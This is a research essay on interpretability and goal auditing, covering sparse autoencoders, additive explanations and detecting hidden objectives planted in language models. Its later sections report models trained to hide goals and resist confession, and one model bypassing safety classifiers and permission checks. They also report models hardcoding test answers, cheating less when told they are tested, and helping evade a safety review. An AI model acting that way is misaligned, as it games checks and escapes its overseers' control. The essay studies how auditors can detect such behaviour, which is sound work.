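|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

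The number of dimensions in the transformers' activations matched that of the factored beliefs to within one. In practice, the joint beliefs needed 2.5 to 11 times as many dimensions as the factored ones, so the reduction was much smaller than the maximum possible.

Hiding one agent's actions makes the sequence simpler, but predicting it takes a more complicated representation, because the unseen actions make the correct beliefs about the two agents depend on each other. In one set of processes, the best possible beliefs had 8 dimensions when all actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's actions were hidden. Transformers trained on the full sequences needed 16 dimensions on average to capture 95% of the variance, and those trained on the partial sequences needed 27. Hiding actions increased the number of dimensions in all ten comparisons, although the models trained on full sequences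 used about twice the 8 dimensions that are theoretically required.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents interacting. We therefore learn little about the data from the fact that such a description exists. The description uses fewer dimensions only if its agents are simple enough. A process can also have several such descriptions, and nobody knows which one a transformer will learn.

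### Text from many sources

Real training text comes from many sources, but no single document draws on all of them. A text that begins "Do not make" might be from an instruction manual or a Reddit thread, and a reader has to work out which while also following what it says. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), Ray, Riechers and Shai studied the simplest version of this problem. Each sequence came from one of two processes, which each had three hidden states and used the same three tokens.

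There are six possible hidden states, three for each source, so the belief has five dimensions. It multiplies two kinds of information: the probability of each source and the belief about the state within that source. Suppose the three states of source A have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if A is the source. The belief then contains these numbers:

| Probability that A is the source | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
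|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The belief about the state within source A is 0.6 in both rows, but a weighted sum that gives 0.30 in one row gives 0.06 in the other. Recovering the 0.6 requires dividing by the probability of source A, which a linear probe can't do.

Ray and colleagues found this geometry in a trained transformer. A linear map from the activations to the predicted beliefs explained about 98.5% of the variance in those beliefs on new sequences, compared with about 45% for an untrained network. They mention that a model could also store the probability of the source separately from the beliefs within each source, so the network didn't have to learn the scaled form. The scaled form emerged most clearly when the network's initial weights were small.

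One proposal is to replace the usual picture of sparse single directions with "sparse dense subspaces". Only a few sources would be plausible for a given text, but each would occupy several dimensions. If that is right for large language models, a sparse autoencoder would tend to break each source into pieces, as it does with the circle of weekdays. However, the transformers in this work were all small and trained on artificial sequences. The same comparison with the true hidden states isn't possible in a language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows what those states are.

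### Test data with independent features

With artificial data, researchers know the correct answer, but they often draw the features independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, point out that some tests of sparse autoencoders use fewer than ten independent features. Absorption and hedging arise when features depend on one another, so passing such a test does not show that an autoencoder would avoid either.

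The benchmark has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is active, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". At most one feature directly below each parent can be active at a time. The benchmark also adds random correlations between features and makes some features much more common than others.

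Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 dictionary features on these data. They matched each dictionary feature to the most similar true feature and checked whether the two were active at the same times. The best type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was almost perfectly readable even though the autoencoders didn't separate it as well.

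The gap reflects more than the harm from dependence, because the benchmark also gives the autoencoders fewer features than they need and packs the true features into few dimensions. The researchers therefore varied the correlations separately. Stronger correlations lowered the F1 score slightly but improved the reconstructions, so someone who judged the autoencoders by reconstruction would have missed that the features were getting worse.

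Other synthetic tests show the same disagreement between measures. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a case with a few very common features and many rare ones, where autoencoders explained up to 71% of the variance but closely matched only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them for the most common features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model with feature correlations of +0.4 and −0.4. Autoencoders that allowed too few active features mixed the correlated features, even when the true directions were perpendicular.

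*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check whether scores designed for real language models track how well an autoencoder recovers the true features. The details of the artificial data therefore matter. SynthSAEBench includes dependent features, but its activations are always a sum of feature directions, with no extra directions for combinations, like the one for "Starbucks". It therefore can't show whether an autoencoder would find such an interaction.

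Benchmarks for explanations of single predictions have a similar gap. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests whether methods find known interactions in eight scenarios, but the features are independent in seven of them. It runs every test twice, once on the true function and once on a model fitted to data from that function. This is useful because a fitted model may miss a real interaction or contain one that isn't in the data, so an explanation that disagrees with the true function may still describe the model correctly.

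### When correlation changes the ranking

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, varied correlation and interaction separately. They judged an explanation by whether it could reproduce the model's predictions. For each feature they drew a curve of its effect, then added up the curves' values for a new case and compared the total with the model's output. They applied this to SHAP and partial dependence, which sets a feature to a given value in every case and averages the predictions. They prove that the sum of partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary when the features are independent.

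With independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, as the theorem predicts. On 13 real data sets, where features were often correlated, SHAP did best. A benchmark with only independent features would therefore have favoured partial dependence, even though it did worse on real data.

A model that multiplies two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs have a joint normal distribution, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Direct calculation gives the share of the model's variance that each kind of additive explanation reproduces:

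| Correlation | Partial dependence | SHAP curves | Best additive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 70% | 78% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 96% | 97% |

The model is the same in every row. Partial dependence ignores the correlation, so each curve averages the product over all values of the other input and comes out flat. SHAP curves average the scores of real cases. When the inputs are strongly correlated, x₂ is usually high if x₁ is high, so the product is close to x₁² and a curve for x₁ alone can reproduce most of it.

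SHAP's better score in this example doesn't mean that it describes the model better. Its curves give each input its own U-shaped effect, but the model only multiplies the inputs. The curves would predict the wrong result if only one input changed. Selbæk and Hammer's measure scores an explanation on how well it predicts cases that resemble the data, where correlation can make an interaction look like a set of individual effects.

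They also propose a check for this problem that takes little computation. One gives each partial dependence curve its own weight in the sum and fits the weights to the model's predictions. If the features are independent, the best weight for every curve is 1, so fitting the weights shouldn't improve predictions on new cases. An improvement suggests that the features are dependent, although badly estimated curves can cause one too. The check would miss the product of two inputs, because its curves are flat and stay flat whatever their weights.

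## What this means for auditing a model's goals

A goal audit is an examination meant to find out what objectives a trained model pursues, including ones it does not state. Nobody can look up an objective in a model's weights, so auditors have to infer it from other evidence:

- They put the model in many situations and look for choices that a particular objective would explain.
- They train probes to read whether the model represents something relevant, such as being in a test.
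- They check which dictionary features are active on a text and what the names of those features suggest.
- They steer the model, for example by weakening its representation of being in a test, and observe whether its behaviour changes.

This evidence needs interpretation. A dictionary feature named "deception" could be active because the model is deceiving the user or the user is asking about a con artist. A model can also represent a concept that has little influence on what it writes. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features raised a toxicity probe's score in Gemma 2 2B and which raised the logit of the next token. Ablating the features that mattered only for the probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Ablating those that mattered only for the token changed the token every time and left the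 score at 101.8. Some separation was inevitable because the features were chosen for mattering to only one of the two, and the separation was less clean for truthfulness.

### Goals that show only in combination

A goal rarely produces one fixed behaviour, because behaviour also depends on the situation and on what the agent believes. For example, a model that aims to protect its developer's reputation might answer dishonestly only when a user asks about a scandal at the developer and the model believes its answer will be published. An auditor who started from an ordinary prompt and changed only the topic, or only the model's belief about publication, would see no difference and couldn't infer the goal from these tests.

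Some goals are closer to XOR. Suppose a model's goal is to be liked by users, so it endorses a political statement exactly when the statement fits the user's politics. Half of the users are left-wing and half right-wing, and both groups see the same statements, which are split the same way. The model then endorses half of the left-wing statements and half of the right-wing ones, and half of the statements shown to each group of users. So neither the statement's politics nor the user's politics has an individual effect on how often the model endorses a statement. Someone who averaged over users would conclude that the model is politically balanced.

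If the conditions are rare, individual effects also reveal little about an AND. Say that a model misbehaves only when two independent conditions coincide, and each is present in a share p of the inputs. The misbehaviour then occurs in p² of the inputs, with a variance of p²(1 − p²). When one condition is present, the model misbehaves at a rate of p, and otherwise never, so the individual effect of that condition has a variance of p³(1 − p). The other condition contributes the same amount. Individual effects therefore carry

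2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p²)] = 2p / (1 + p)

of the variance. If each condition is present in 1% of inputs, this is about 2%, and the other 98% comes from the interaction.

The auditor may also never see the behaviour. Both conditions are present in one input out of 10,000, so 1,000 random tests have just under a 10% chance of including such an input. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tests. If the auditor includes one of the conditions in every test, 1,000 tests contain an average of 10 inputs with both conditions.

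Developers care about behaviours this rare. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete users' tasks and not pursuing a goal of its own.

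When many conditions must hold together, individual effects can explain little even if no condition is rare. If k independent conditions are each present half the time, individual effects carry k / (2ᵏ − 1) of the variance:

| Conditions needed | Variance carried by individual effects | Joint cases in 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 250 |
| 3 | 43% | 125 |
| 5 | 16% | 31 |
| 10 | 1% | 1 |

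With five conditions, an auditor would see the behaviour about 31 times but would still explain it badly if they looked at one condition at a time.

Auditors rarely know the conditions in advance. A list of 100 candidate conditions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Testing each combination 30 times would take 148,500 runs for the pairs and almost 4.9 million for the triples.

These calculations assume that conditions are independent, but real conditions may be correlated. For example, questions about a scandal might come mostly from journalists, who publish what they learn. If two conditions each held for 1% of real inputs and always occurred together, both would hold for 1% of real inputs, a hundred times the share in tests that vary them independently at the same rates. Like the benchmarks that use independent features, such tests could mislead auditors about how a model behaves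 on real inputs.

### Audits of planted goals

Researchers test audits by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They taught a model about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those flaws and keep this objective secret. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

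The successful teams' methods included dictionary features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the dictionary features contributed on their own.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports later experiments with AI agents as auditors. A single agent found the model's objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The researchers describe interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data as key to winning the auditing game. One agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. The success rates may not carry over to other models, because the researchers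 developed the agent on the same game they used to test it.

The planted objective is a good example of a goal that shows up in combinations of features. It produces odd behavior only when a request lets the model apply one of its beliefs about reward models. These behaviors look unrelated until the auditor finds the belief that connects them.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if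 any of them was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

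The three best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average for any type of training. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

Dictionary features did help the agent find one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without additional tools and in 8 of 16 with dictionary features. Features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. With other tools, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

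Another behaviour depended more clearly on a combination. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so a test had to involve both an Anthropic researcher and something to criticise. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that used activations helped. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI labs, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

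The dictionary features probably failed here for a simpler reason than additivity. The tool read activations from only 50 generic prompts. If none of them came from an Anthropic researcher who wanted feedback, a feature for that combination would have stayed inactive even if the dictionary contained one. To reduce noise, the tool also discarded positions in the text where the active features had no common theme. This could remove unexpected pairs of unrelated features, which someone looking for combinations needs to see.

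An agent can also see one of the relevant conditions and fail to work out the rest. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The tool found features for competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the cheating.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training leaves traces in a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to exploit these traces by looking for concepts that are active at the start of the model's answer but appear nowhere in the prompt. Similar strategies worked on the models from Marks and colleagues. They are less useful for natural behaviours, which usually depend on something in the prompt that therefore doesn't look out of place.

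Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on such behaviours. They had an AI investigator look for unexpected answers to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. When explaining code, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the call randomNum(10, 2) in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review because its system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". This is a joint effect, since the instruction could hardly have caused this harm without the employee's request.

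A second AI model then tried to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It had the original conversation and, in some runs, access to dictionary features or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of these three aids improved its predictions. This held for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One of the tools that write descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

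A list of active dictionary features has the same problem, because nothing in it connects one feature to another. But additivity can't be the whole explanation for the poor results, because the other two tools produce sentences, which can express any relationship, and they didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the missing connection may be in the weights rather than the activations, or that the activations contain it but current tools don't extract it.

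The experiment also leaves out some joint effects because the researchers filtered out edits that changed several things at once. This filtering can hide cues that are each enough to trigger a behaviour, just as ablating one part of a model at a time misses the inputs of an OR gate.

Asking a model about its own behaviour is another option. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own answers, and they became about as good at it as Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than one of the two. But in a separate test, other models trained on the same data predicted a model's behaviour just as well as that model did, so there was no sign that the models had special access to the causes of their own behaviour.

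### Test awareness in recent system cards

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, contain some evidence on how an internal representation affects behaviour. Much of it concerns whether models behave well partly because they recognise that they are being tested. This is a good place to look for interactions, because a belief about being tested should matter mainly when the model has an opportunity to misbehave.

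Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 with dictionary features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. In a steering experiment quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, inhibiting the model's representations of being tested led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had shown only modest effects on behaviour so far. According to the Claude Mythos 5 card, from the same month, that model didn't always mention its awareness of tests, which Anthropic had also found for Opus 4.8.

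A modest average can hide a strong effect in a few situations. If suppressing test awareness raises misbehaviour by 40 percentage points in 5% of scenarios and has no effect in the others, the average rises by only 2 points. Increases in some scenarios can also cancel decreases in others.

Telling a model it is in a test is a cruder version of the same experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with two versions of Claude Fable in an environment with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

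| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

All these rates would be zero without a shortcut to take, so the four-run interaction between the shortcut and the line is −4 points for Fable 5.1 and −27 points for Fable 5.2. Testing the line only on tasks without a shortcut would show no effect on cheating for either model. The experiment covers a single environment, and peralice, who chose the change that was most revealing in earlier tests, calls the results very tentative.

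Anthropic now also looks for test awareness in individual transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal evidence connects test awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. This seems right, because a transcript's score doesn't show what the model would have done without the awareness. Showing that requires comparing runs with and without it.

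The way auditors select features can also build in the assumption that features act additively. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used gradients to identify causally important dictionary features. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in one feature while the others stay fixed. When both inputs of an OR gate are on, both gradients are zero, so a ranking by gradients would put both inputs at the bottom. Nobody has shown that this affected the audit.

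Anthropic recognises that a model's goals can depend on circumstances. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses context-dependent misalignment separately from pervasive misalignment. The company considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

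### Has additivity hidden a goal from auditors?

No published audit appears to have missed a goal because an explanation added up the effects of interacting features as if they were independent. The evidence that this could happen is indirect, and comes from the mathematics, experiments on other tasks, and behaviours that depend on combinations of features. When auditors miss a planted behaviour, there are usually other possible reasons, such as unsuitable prompts or a failure to follow up on good evidence, and nobody knows which goals they miss in a real model.

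Researchers could test this directly by planting the same behaviour in two models. One condition would trigger it in the first model, while the second would require a combination of two conditions. They would make the behaviour equally common in both models, then measure how often auditors find it with additive tools and with tools that also test interactions.

Additive tools will probably often be enough. A model that acts on a combination of features has to compute it somewhere, and it may represent the result along its own direction, which a probe or dictionary feature can detect. LLaMA represented XORs this way.

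*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows that planted goals can have such directions. The researchers added small sets of weights to a Mistral model and a Qwen model to plant three objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles and slipping in support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They removed the part of the activations that a reference dictionary could explain and trained a sparse autoencoder on the rest. Some of its features clearly matched the planted objectives. The models had expressed these objectives on every audit prompt, and suppressing the matching features eliminated the objectives from their answers.

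But the researchers found these features by comparing prompts that brought out each objective with prompts that didn't. An auditor who doesn't know the objective has no such prompts. If a goal depends on a rare combination, its direction may be active only when that combination occurs. The auditor could read the goal with a simple probe or dictionary, but only after finding an input that triggers it.

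Combining methods can help with this search. A document in the training data may mention all the relevant conditions together, so someone who searches the data doesn't have to guess them separately. A model may also generate user messages that resemble its training data, as one did for the Anthropic researchers, and these messages may mention the conditions together too. But using several methods on the same inputs doesn't help if none of those inputs contains the combination.

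Some goals are much easier to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. Interactions between features hardly matter for finding goals as open as these.

Auditors can also test combinations deliberately, which takes far fewer tests than there are pairs. Suppose an auditor includes each of 100 conditions in each test with a probability of one half. Any given pair then appears in about a quarter of the tests. Forty tests have a 95% chance of covering all 4,950 pairs, and 113 tests have the same chance of covering all 161,700 triples. If one pair always triggers the behaviour, the auditor would see it in about 10 of the 40 tests, and the two responsible conditions would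 usually be the only ones present in all of those.

Making the conditions more common also means that individual effects account for a larger share of the variance. An additive analysis of well-designed tests can therefore find a combination that it would miss in data from ordinary use.

Real tests would need to be larger. A prompt with 50 conditions would look very strange, some conditions exclude each other, and models often misbehave only some of the time. The auditor also has to think of the right conditions. Still, testing each pair separately may be affordable. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1–2 for an investigation with 5 to 15 prompt edits. At that price, one investigation for each of 4,950 pairs would cost $5,000–10,000, and one for each triple would cost $160,000–320,000 in total. A larger target model would be more expensive to run.

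### Checks that auditors can report

Auditors could start by publishing which conditions they varied and how often each pair occurred together. If they never saw a behaviour, they can also give an upper limit on its rate. With no cases in n random tests, the 95% limit is about 3/n, so 1,000 tests without a case only rule out rates above about 0.3%. Two independent conditions that each occur in 1% of tests occur together in only 0.01%, so a behaviour that requires both would be at least 30 times rarer than that limit.

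When auditors explain a behaviour with a list of internal features, they can report the additivity residual on held-out subsets of those features, as Ma and colleagues did. They can also report how often the additive prediction gets the direction of a change wrong.

The same approach works for conditions in prompts, but the overall error is misleading when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in one case out of 10,000, a rule that always predicts good behaviour is right 99.99% of the time. Auditors should report the error separately for cases where several suspicious conditions coincide.

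For a short list of suspected pairs, auditors can report the four-run interaction with its margin of error. This requires more data than comparing two versions of a prompt. With 30 answers for each of the four versions and rates near 50%, the margin is about 36 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 384 answers per version. Auditors who test all 4,950 pairs at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 250 false alarms, so they need to confirm promising pairs on new prompts.

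Auditors who ablate or steer internal features should do so jointly as well as one at a time. Suppose a model has one feature for being in a test and another for being graded, and either is enough to make it behave well. Suppressing one of them might leave the rate of misbehaviour at 5%, while suppressing both raises it to 45%. An auditor who tried only one would wrongly conclude that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on being observed. A large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model whatever its direction, so joint interventions should be compared with a control that adds random directions of the same total size. Auditors should also report the results for each scenario, because an average can hide a large effect in a few of them.
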